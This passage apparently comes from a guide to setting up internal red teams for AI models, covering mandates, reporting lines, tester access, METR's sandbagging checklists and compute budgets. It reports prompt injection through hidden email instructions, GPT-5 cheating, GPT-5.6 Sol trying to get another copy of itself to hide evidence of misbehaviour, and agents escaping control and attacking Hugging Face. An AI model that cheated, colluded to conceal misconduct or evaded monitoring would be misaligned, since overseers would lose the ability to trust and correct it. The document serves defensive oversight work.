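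*Organization Matters*, by Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University, provides more recent evidence from interviews with 17 practitioners in China who test generative AI. The researchers recruited the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They used two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, two at outside testing firms, two on government projects and five at universities. These 15 interviews averaged 46 minutes and covered daily routines, attack methods, tools, relations with colleagues and the strain of handling harmful content. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with 266 codes, which they grouped into 31 categories and then into broader themes.

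Red teaming usually started late. Eleven participants described tests that began after engineers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive rework, and some managers made clear they did not want one. On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later.

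Another participant's team got into an AI weather-prediction system through a back door, paused the sensors and generated fake disaster reports. Managers liked the reports at first and thought they could use them for promotion on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to repair it.

In other organisations, compliance narrowed the scope of red teaming. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four team members divided a keyword list among themselves and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her firm aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety because regulators were unlikely to pursue any but the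 least compliant firm.

Familiarity with the model's developers caused a different problem. One participant said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, and so try attacks the developers have already defended against. On another project, a manager told testers to skip attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. A team that followed this instruction would never run a regression test, so it would not notice if a fix had failed.

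Many red teams also had little power. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team was four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and at one of them managers gradually assigned all testing of AI-generated pornography to women after men objected or left.

A sponsor could have helped with several of these problems. In the weather case, someone senior to the furious managers could have decided whether to rebuild the system while the team continued its work. Ren, Cheon and Li also recommend support from leadership. A sponsor can do little about over-familiarity, but an AI developer could reduce it by giving most of its red team full internal knowledge and regularly bringing in a few people who know only what an attacker would. According to the Defense Science Board, the US Missile Defense Agency had a similar mix,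 though for a different reason. One kind of red team worked out which countermeasures an enemy might build, and had hardly any contact with the defenders. Another looked for weaknesses in the defences, which required a continuous exchange of detailed information.

The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Participants recruited acquaintances, who may share their complaints, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Five of the 15 were university researchers, who do not work under a product team's deadlines. The study identifies employers only by type, and Chinese content rules shaped some of its findings, so the results may not apply to a developer like Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The interviewers also heard mostly the red teamers' side of each dispute. Still, the accounts of managers stopping or softening tests closely match what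 the American task force described 22 years earlier in a very different setting.

### What to put in the mandate

The sponsor should put the support in writing, because a manager under deadline pressure can easily dispute a remembered promise. Two or three pages are enough to settle the main points:

1. The mandate lists what the team may test, including checkpoints, models in internal use, monitoring systems and account rules. Zenko complained that companies often draw the scope of a penetration test so narrowly that it becomes pointless. If an executive excludes a system, the mandate gives the executive's name and reason.
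2. The team chooses its own targets for a fixed share of its time, perhaps a third. The sponsor and product teams can propose the rest.
3. The team may run some tests unannounced. Zenko described organisations that learned of a test in advance and installed new intrusion monitors, or warned employees about phishing just before it began. The test then measured a level of alertness that would not last.
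4. The head of the red team reports to someone who does not own the launch date. This person also decides on the team's pay and promotions.
5. Serious findings move upwards on a clock. For example, if the responsible engineers have not answered within two working days, the finding goes to the sponsor, and after two more it goes to the chief executive. If the sponsor is the obstacle, the team can skip that step.
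6. The mandate says who may see the findings. The Defense Science Board counted leaks among the causes of failure, so some confidentiality is reasonable, but it should not prevent staff from reporting a danger to a regulator.
7. Only named executives may accept a risk, and only in writing.

Risk acceptance needs the most care. Suppose that in week 24 the red team finds that the coding assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email in 7 of 50 attempts. Engineers reduce this to 2 of 50 but can't lower it further before launch. A useful acceptance would state both results and describe what an attacker could do. It might limit email access to 1,000 trial customers and expire after 60 days, or sooner if anyone reports a real attack. The head of product would sign it, and the red team would add its own opinion, including any disagreement. If nobody renewed the acceptance, engineers would switch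 off email access.

The document should also include the number of attempts. Two successes in 50 attempts could easily come from a true rate of 10%, so an executive who reads only "4%" may underestimate the risk she is accepting.

The mandate should also settle what happens if a test is unfinished by the launch date. A simple rule is to treat an unfinished test as a failed one for the part of the product it covers. If the team is still testing email access in week 26, the company can delay the launch or release the assistant without email access. An executive can also accept the risk, but must sign a statement that nobody knows how often the attack works. Without such a rule, the product team can launch before testing is finished because nobody told it to stop.

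None of this requires the red team to hold a veto. In a draft memorandum for the Secretary of Defense, the task force wrote that red teams "are not an oversight function". It wanted the defenders to learn from the exercise and come out stronger. At an AI developer, findings that help engineers also inform release decisions, so engineers may be less open with testers than they would be in a training exercise. Leaving the release decision to someone else reduces this problem somewhat and spares the red team from weighing the commercial cost of its own findings.

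### Where to place the team

A red team can sit under the product organisation, security, research or a separate safety function.

| Placed under | Main gain | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Engineers hear about a flaw quickly and can start fixing it the same day | The manager who promised the launch date also controls the testers' pay and priorities |
| Security | Staff already know how to run attacks, keep findings confidential and handle emergencies | People trained to look for break-ins may overlook harmful answers to ordinary users |
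| Research | Testers get early checkpoints and work beside experts in elicitation | They share managers with the people who train the model, and may prefer inventing attacks to repeating old ones |
| Separate safety function | The team's manager has no launch target | Testers may hear about changes late, and engineers may dismiss them as outsiders |

These gains and costs are mostly inferred, as nobody appears to have compared the four arrangements directly. But the military cases, the Navy's and the US Air Force's, favour a reporting line outside the programme under test. The Air Force's red team named independence from the project offices as a condition of its success. It judged itself by whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase, which is a good test of whether an independent team has become too far removed from decisions.

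A company that trains its own models should probably place red teaming in a separate safety function and send red teamers to the training and product teams' weekly meetings so that they hear about changes in time. A small company that adapts someone else's model may have only a few security staff, and it can give them the work provided that the sponsor comes from outside the product team.

In small teams, the same people often both attack and repair a system. Several participants in *Organization Matters* worked this way, including one who designed attacks, ran them, and wrote up improvements for other departments. This is efficient, but someone other than the author of a fix should confirm that it works.

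### From a test result to a release decision

The largest developers have written down how test results reach the people who decide on a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations to see whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. Because a good score is not conclusive, the company also considers red teaming by human experts, outside evaluations and expert opinion. It treats the capabilities found in a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The rule suggested above for unfinished tests follows the same logic.

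OpenAI then considers whether its safeguards are sufficient. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added further protections. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why, and lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations that inform the document.

This is fairly close to the written acceptance in the email example, but the framework does not specify who signs. It refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for deployment governance. Under the April 2025 version of that policy, the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and the board could reverse it.

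The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope than a red team needs. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released and covers internal use only in some cases, although the company's separate reviews of training runs and internal deployment fill part of this gap. Its threshold for harm is also very high, so a finding that a model leaked customers' addresses might never enter the framework's process. The red team's mandate has to provide another route for such findings.

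Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, gave the decision to deploy a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before deploying, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Staff could also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic has since replaced this version. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, a model that had reached a critical level of capability could not go on general release until a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate.

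Under all of these policies, testers supply evidence and senior people decide. The policies give much less detail on how a red teamer's finding gets into the documents those people read. A summary for executives can easily turn "we broke it in two days" into "testing identified some areas for improvement". The sponsor should therefore be present when senior people make the decision, and the red team should approve the wording of its own findings.

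### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can have a detailed framework and its managers can still be accused of putting speed first. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

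According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

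No court has ruled on California's claims against OpenAI, and the company denies being unusually careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company also promised to lean towards disclosing such incidents even when their significance was uncertain.

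An earlier suit by the state of Florida bears more directly on sponsorship. Florida alleges that OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model a one-week evaluation and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. This too is only an allegation, and the one-week evaluation may have been separate from the outside red teaming of the same model, for which Chen estimates testers had two and a half months.

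If either case reaches trial, the lawyers may well ask what managers knew about the tests and who decided to proceed. A signed and dated risk acceptance would show both, but it could also help the plaintiff, so company lawyers may discourage staff from writing such things down. The sponsor should settle this with the legal department when drafting the mandate, before there is a finding that anyone would prefer to leave unrecorded.

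### Depending on one person

One objection to having a sponsor is that the red team comes to depend heavily on that person. Sponsors change jobs, lose interest and lose arguments. They may soften bad news before passing it on. Red teamers who owe their budget to one executive may also begin to guess what she would like to hear, which the Defense Science Board regarded as a way of losing independence. A sponsor can resist only people of similar or lower rank. If Florida's account is correct, a vice-president who supported the safety staff could not have given them more time once the chief executive had refused.

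Reporting to the board of directors reduces this dependence. The head of the red team might meet a board committee every quarter, without the sponsor present, and be free to contact its chair between meetings. A chief executive who overrules the team then has to expect questions from directors who can reverse the decision. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives material changes to the framework, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees severe risks for the purposes of EU law, but the framework gives the red team no direct way to report to either.

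Written risk acceptance also helps when a sponsor leaves, because her successor inherits a list of open risks, each with an owner and an end date, instead of unwritten agreements. The Navy's programme outlasted many officials, probably in part because it had stable funding and answered to a post that someone always filled.

Both remedies have weaknesses. Directors get most of their information from management, may want the launch as much as the executives do, and can do little about a dispute one week before launch if their committee meets quarterly. Written acceptance can become a routine in which an executive signs dozens of forms without reading them. The company can make this harder by limiting how many times anyone may renew an acceptance before it goes to the board.

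The task force thought that changing an organisation's culture would do far more for red teaming than creating new institutions or putting someone in charge, and it observed that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them. A sponsor can influence that culture a little, for instance by publicly thanking a red teamer whose finding delayed a launch. But culture changes slowly, and a company setting up its first red team can't wait for it. In the meantime, the company can name a deputy sponsor from a different department and put the team's budget in the annual plan, so that the work continues if the sponsor resigns halfway through a training run.

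## Giving the red team models and internal documentation

Suppose a red team is testing whether a new coding assistant will write malware, and the company gives the team only the chat window that customers will use. The team asks for a keystroke recorder 200 times and gets 200 refusals. The model may be unable to write one, it may be able to but trained to refuse, or it may have written the program every time and a filter blocked the answer. Engineers would respond differently in each case, but the team can't tell from the chat window which one it is facing.

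### What each kind of access shows

A red team that tests the product as customers see it can find out how hard it is for an outsider to get something harmful from it. The result covers all the protections an attacker faces, including account bans, but doesn't show which one stopped an attack.

Switching off the filters shows how much the model's own refusal training contributes. If the assistant writes the recorder in 60 of 200 attempts, the company is relying heavily on its filters, and any way around them is dangerous.

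If the helpful-only model writes a working recorder, it has an ability that the safeguards need to block. If it still fails after serious elicitation, it probably lacks the ability, and the team can spend its time elsewhere.

Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help explain a result and is particularly useful for spotting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, and also caught it cheating many times. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, its automated monitor flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, but staff read them and found that all were false alarms. This is fairly weak evidence that the model was trying its best, because METR had only 81 transcripts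 with visible reasoning and the monitor had missed about a fifth of the artificial examples in an earlier trial.

Earlier checkpoints show when a problem began. If the checkpoint from week 7 ignores people who falsely claim to be system administrators and the one from week 10 obeys them, engineers can look at the data they added in week 8.

The right to fine-tune lets the team find out what an attacker could get by training the model further. OpenAI did not test GPT-5 by fine-tuning it for specific dangerous tasks, according to its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It did fine-tune gpt-oss, whose weights it published, on biological and cyber tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI considered helpful-only models sufficient because it was not releasing the weights. This reasoning works less well when customers can fine-tune a hosted model, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues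 (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It also depends on nobody stealing the weights.

The deepest access is to a model's weights and to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can use these to look for behaviour that ordinary questions don't trigger, such as a backdoor that works only when a user types a secret phrase.

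Giving the team access to log-probabilities is a smaller step that can still help a lot. These show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose the assistant starts its reply to a malware request with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts on average. A team that tries 1,000 times has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the team can read the figure from one attempt, though it still has to check whether the rest of the reply would be useful to a criminal.

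### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access, along with information and time, into three levels. They wrote for outside evaluators and believe the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
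| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, filters that testers can switch off | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients (how small changes inside the model affect its output), the filters themselves, fine-tuning towards any goal the testers define |
| Information | Topics in and missing from the training data, system prompt, tools, brief statements about internal tests, safeguard design and performance | Settings for tools and data connections, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
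| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | The biggest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels give companies and testers a shared vocabulary, but they are based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has tested them by giving similar teams different levels of access and comparing what they found. Researchers have shown the value of the deepest access mainly on models with public weights, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used it on a closed model. The time requirement is also a little odd, because Charnock and colleagues write that AL1 testers would lack the time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet give them the same 20-day minimum as AL2 testers.

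The model and information rows apply almost unchanged to an internal team, but the time row doesn't, because a standing team has no final day. The team instead needs a promise that old checkpoints will stay available, so that in week 22 it can rerun an attack from week 10 on the same model.

The last row doesn't carry over well either. An outside evaluator may need only AL1 for a minor update, but someone has to establish that the update is minor, and the red team often does this. An internal team at a company that trains its own models should therefore have AL2 by default. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading developers. AL3 makes sense for particular investigations, such as one into a suspected backdoor.

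A company that adapts someone else's model usually can't give its red team checkpoints or activations. It can still let the team switch off the filters the company added, and ask the supplier for the remaining access.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test because the team needs fewer attempts. But Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who can only send the model questions will struggle to find a backdoor even if they have the full dataset, and that extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them.

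### What the team needs to know

Public documents are rarely detailed enough for a red team. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI writes that it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information, and classifiers to help keep out harmful content. A red teamer would want to know which topics the filters covered, in which languages, and roughly how much got through.

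For the coding assistant, the team should have seven documents before it plans a round:

1. **A training data summary.** Suppose engineers filtered out malware in English but never ran the filter on Russian text. A team that doesn't know this may test in English, find that the model knows little about malware, and wrongly conclude that the filter worked.
2. **Changes since the last version.** The batch of conversations from week 8 taught the model to obey supposed administrators. Without a note about the new data, the team has no particular reason to pose as one, and may spend the round rerunning old attacks.
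3. **Known failures.** If support staff already know that the assistant leaks passwords when a conversation gets very long, a team without this list may spend three days rediscovering the leak. It could have used those days to find out whether the leak also happens with private files.
4. **Safeguard design.** Suppose a filter reads only the assistant's final answer. A team that doesn't know this will probably keep rewording its requests, when it should be checking whether the assistant can write malware straight to a file that the filter never reads.
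5. **Tool permissions.** If the team tests an assistant that can only read files, and engineers give staff a version that can delete them, the team has tested the wrong system. The opposite mistake wastes time on attacks that can't happen.
6. **Earlier test results, with methods and numbers of attempts.** "The model failed to write working malware" could describe five attempts with a basic prompt or 5,000 with good tools. A team that assumes the latter may skip a test nobody has done properly.
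7. **Planned uses.** A team that expects programmers to check every line will test short conversations. If the company plans to let the assistant work unattended overnight, the team should test what it does after six hours without supervision.

The list of changes has to include small ones made late. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind reported "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released, and acknowledged that the summary in the model card left them out. The changes may well have been harmless, but a red team should be able to check that for itself.

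METR had a more disruptive version problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final, and a day later that a bug might have affected the results and it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. An outsider can do little about this except work quickly. Inside a company, an engineer who finds such a bug should have to tell the red team the same day.

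### METR's checklist

METR first used what it called an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. It asked OpenAI about matters that testing alone could not settle, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public report on GPT-5 leaves out some of the checklist's details and wording, as Sato, who answered questions about the redactions, confirmed on the forum LessWrong. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary that paired its own assumptions with OpenAI's statements:

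| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
| --- | --- |
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured abilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
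| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's safety or security work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and humans had some oversight of any security-critical task it performed |
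| METR's forecast of future abilities rested on reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

The first row shows why a red team needs both access to a model and documentation about it. If engineers had penalised the model in training for writing down bad intentions, the 81 transcripts could look innocent even if the model had such intentions. METR could read the model's reasoning, but it needed information from OpenAI to judge how far to trust that reasoning.

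METR did not verify the statements independently, but an internal red team can investigate them. It can read the permission settings to see whether the model has access to security systems, and ask the engineers who designed the training rewards whether any reward penalised particular kinds of reasoning. Where the team can't check an answer, a named engineer should sign it, so that the engineer has a reason to check before answering "no".

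Answering questions also takes time. METR sent its questions on 5 November and received replies to the most critical ones on 10 November, when almost half of its two weeks had passed. A company can avoid this delay by keeping the answers up to date between rounds.

### What OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, the arrangement had become more of a routine. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received:

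- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards;
- access to the model with its raw reasoning;
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a coding agent;
- updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire METR had used earlier in the year.

The setup guide matters because a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. In November, METR's preliminary tests suggested that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in Codex than in METR's own software. METR suspected that Codex suited different kinds of work. A guide from the developer makes it easier for testers to rule out bad setup as the cause of a low score.

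The questionnaire came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Testing the models could not have revealed all of this. For example, METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through long chains of steps without writing them down, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This limit follows from the models' architecture and makes it more likely that someone reading the reasoning would notice a complicated plot.

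OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. In some of them, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such obvious misconduct. But METR worried that later models might learn to avoid detection, and wrote that checking for this would require deep access to internal systems, which a traditional test before release does not provide. An internal red team could have that access from the start, and the incident reports could be among the known failures it is given.

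### What companies report giving outsiders

For its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the best access they had given any outside evaluator before release. Three of them answered as follows:

| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Query limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only model | 2 to 3 weeks | Higher than customers' limits, but capped |
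| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model | More than 5 weeks | Higher than customers' limits, but capped |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Higher than customers' limits, but capped |

The Chinese developer Z.ai reported giving evaluators a helpful-only or base model with no query limits. None of the four reported letting outsiders fine-tune the model or see its weights or activations. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI and Meta reported giving helpful-only access, and Google DeepMind again reported switching off filters. All three reported capping queries.

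These are the companies' own descriptions, and because they cover the best access any tester received, they probably overstate what most testers got. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them about their five weeks of access. OpenAI reported a shorter period for GPT-5 than the four weeks Chen lists for METR, which suggests that companies don't all count access the same way.

Query limits can matter as much as the number of weeks the red team has for testing. If an automated attack needs 10,000 attempts and the company allows 1,000 a day, that attack takes ten working days.

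OpenAI also reported that outside tests of GPT-5 finished after staff were already using the model widely. Any company that works this way depends on its internal red team to find problems before widespread staff use begins, so that team should get the model earlier than outside testers and with fewer restrictions.

### Full knowledge or an outsider's view

There is a reasonable case against telling red teamers everything. Real attackers don't have a filter's source code, so an attack that depends on it may never happen. Knowing the design can also limit a tester's imagination, as one practitioner in *Organization Matters* observed.

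Real attackers have advantages that a red team lacks. Thousands of them can work on a popular product for months, and they share what they find. A team of five with two weeks can partly make up for this by starting with the knowledge that outsiders would gradually piece together. OpenAI said in its 2026 survey answers that this kind of knowledge had made the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the company's safeguards more rigorous.

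The red team should have full knowledge when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible or to learn what the model can do. It also needs full knowledge to test whether a model deceives its developers, because the team reads the model's reasoning and needs to know how engineers trained it. Testers should have only what an outsider has when the aim is to estimate how much effort an attack would take, or whether the company's monitoring staff would notice it.

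Red teamers should test the product as outsiders first, since they can't forget its design once they have read about it. In each round, two of them might attack it for a week with an ordinary account while their colleagues study the internal documents. The colleagues then attack with full knowledge, and the first pair tries to reproduce the successful attacks without inside help.

Suppose the informed testers get past a filter in two hours by watching its scores, and the pair without the scores fails to get past it in 40 hours. Engineers should still repair the filter, because scores can leak and attackers are patient, but they can first repair any flaw that both groups found.

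### Reducing the risk of leaks

Security staff have good reasons to worry about this access. A red teamer with a helpful-only model and a list of working jailbreaks has much of what a criminal would want, and so does anyone who steals her password. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that outsiders can work out parts of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. Someone who tests for several companies may also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

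Their remedies mostly come from industries such as finance and medicine, where inspectors routinely see confidential material. They think these measures would probably be enough, though nobody has tested them on this problem. For an internal red team, the most useful are:

- **Named users.** Each person has their own account, with access only to what their part of the test requires. A shared team login makes it impossible to know who downloaded what.
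- **Logging.** The company records every query to a model with reduced safeguards and every document someone opens.
- **Expiry dates.** Accounts close automatically when the round ends. Two companies in the 2025 survey said that they gave staff helpful-only models for a limited time, and only for legitimate research.
- **Separate handling of architecture secrets.** Most red teamers never need to know how large the model is or how its layers fit together. An engineer can answer a specific question, such as whether the model can reason at length without writing anything down, and keep the design itself in a separate system.

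Expiry dates also protect against forgotten exceptions. A monthly renewal might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' chats much sooner.

Several companies in the survey said they did not keep outside evaluators' queries, and the EU code forbids companies from storing or analysing them without permission. An internal team has less privacy, but the security department should still hold the logs of its queries and keep them from the people training the model until the team has reported.

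Models with reduced safeguards also need contained test environments, and outside assessors who work within the company need contracts that match their level of access.

Each restriction delays the red team's work. If three managers have to approve every account, a two-week round may be half over before anyone can log in. A single coordinator can collect the approvals. If an owner hasn't answered within two working days, the request should go to the executive sponsor, as an unanswered finding would.

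### An example access request

In week 20, the red team tests the coding assistant before staff start using it. The assistant will be able to read email and run programs. The team submits this request at the start of week 18:

1. **Question:** Can instructions hidden in an email make the assistant run a program or send files to a stranger, and does the monitoring team notice?
2. **Models:** The exact checkpoint staff will receive in week 21, identified by its version number; its helpful-only version; and the checkpoint from week 15 for comparison.
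3. **Access:** Visible reasoning, filters that the team can switch off one at a time, filter scores and log-probabilities. The team does not request fine-tuning, weights or activations, because no test in this round uses them.
4. **Documents:** All seven on the list above, including every change since week 15 and the permissions staff will actually have.
5. **Signed answers:** The head of post-training confirms that there are no known bugs in the checkpoint, that nobody trained it on the team's earlier attacks, and whether any training penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.
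6. **People:** Five named red teamers. Two of them receive only an ordinary staff account and no documents until Thursday.
7. **Dates:** Documents arrive by the end of week 18. Accounts open on Monday of week 20 and close on Friday. The sponsor can extend them by one week for a retest.
8. **Records:** The security department keeps the logs for a year. Engineers who train the model can see them once the team has reported.
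9. **Late changes:** Anyone who alters the checkpoint, the filters or the permissions after Monday tells the team the same day.

If the team doesn't receive something on the list, it says so in its report, next to each conclusion the missing item affects. For example, without the week 15 checkpoint, the team could report that hidden instructions worked in 7 of 50 attempts, but not whether the problem was new.

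## Estimating and protecting the compute budget

Suppose the red team receives every model and document it requested for week 20, but only enough processor time to send the assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions, and none of them works. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, so an attacker who sent 10,000 such emails might succeed 100 times. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 100 times as many attempts.

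Companies measure processor time in chip-hours (one chip running for an hour) or in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

### What uses the compute

In one automated attack on the coding assistant, an attacking model writes an email, reads the assistant's response and tries to improve the email. The assistant reads each version, reasons about it and uses its tools. A grader, usually a third model, then reads the whole exchange and decides whether the attack worked. If the attacker uses 15,000 tokens, the assistant 25,000 and the grader 10,000, one attempt takes 50,000 tokens. (These inputs are made up, as are the others in the calculations below unless they come from a named source.)

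The team has to run each attack several times because a model can respond differently to the same words. Longer tasks use much more compute, and an assistant that works unattended overnight may use tens of millions of tokens in one run. Elicitation by fine-tuning requires compute to train a copy of the model, often several times with different settings, and to test each copy. Whenever engineers fix a flaw, the team has to rerun the attack that found it, along with the regression tests.

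OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to break out of its research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Because this automated red teaming has no natural end, the company has to decide how much of it to run.

Monitoring the tests also uses compute. Since August 2026, OpenAI has monitored all evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. It estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

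### How results change with the budget

A model that fails a task may simply have run out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the testing company Irregular gave models many more tokens than usual on their private hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

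The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt, and the next 5.4 would take 200 million.

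AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the most capable models, the horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model could finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In simulations of this kind, AISI found that the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

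Newer models benefit more from a large budget. Over the past year, the estimated growth in time horizons was about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A red team that keeps the same low limit for each new model can therefore underestimate how much capabilities have improved.

A low token limit is still useful for some tests. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap because, without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. A red team can use a small fixed budget to compare checkpoints and a much larger one to find out what the latest checkpoint can do.

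More compute helps on some tasks more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. They raised the token limits above the usual level and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged across the models.

| Benchmark | Usual and raised token limits | Gain from the raised limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
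| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 on its own scale | 14.2 |

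Raising the token limit on the two software benchmarks produced small gains partly because the starting limits were already high. If the baseline is 1 million tokens instead, AISI puts the improvement from increasing the limit to 10 million at about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The number of submissions needed to get 90% of the gain from resubmitting also varied by benchmark. It was three on FrontierMath and HealthBench but 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, where a tester who allowed only three would have missed much of the improvement.

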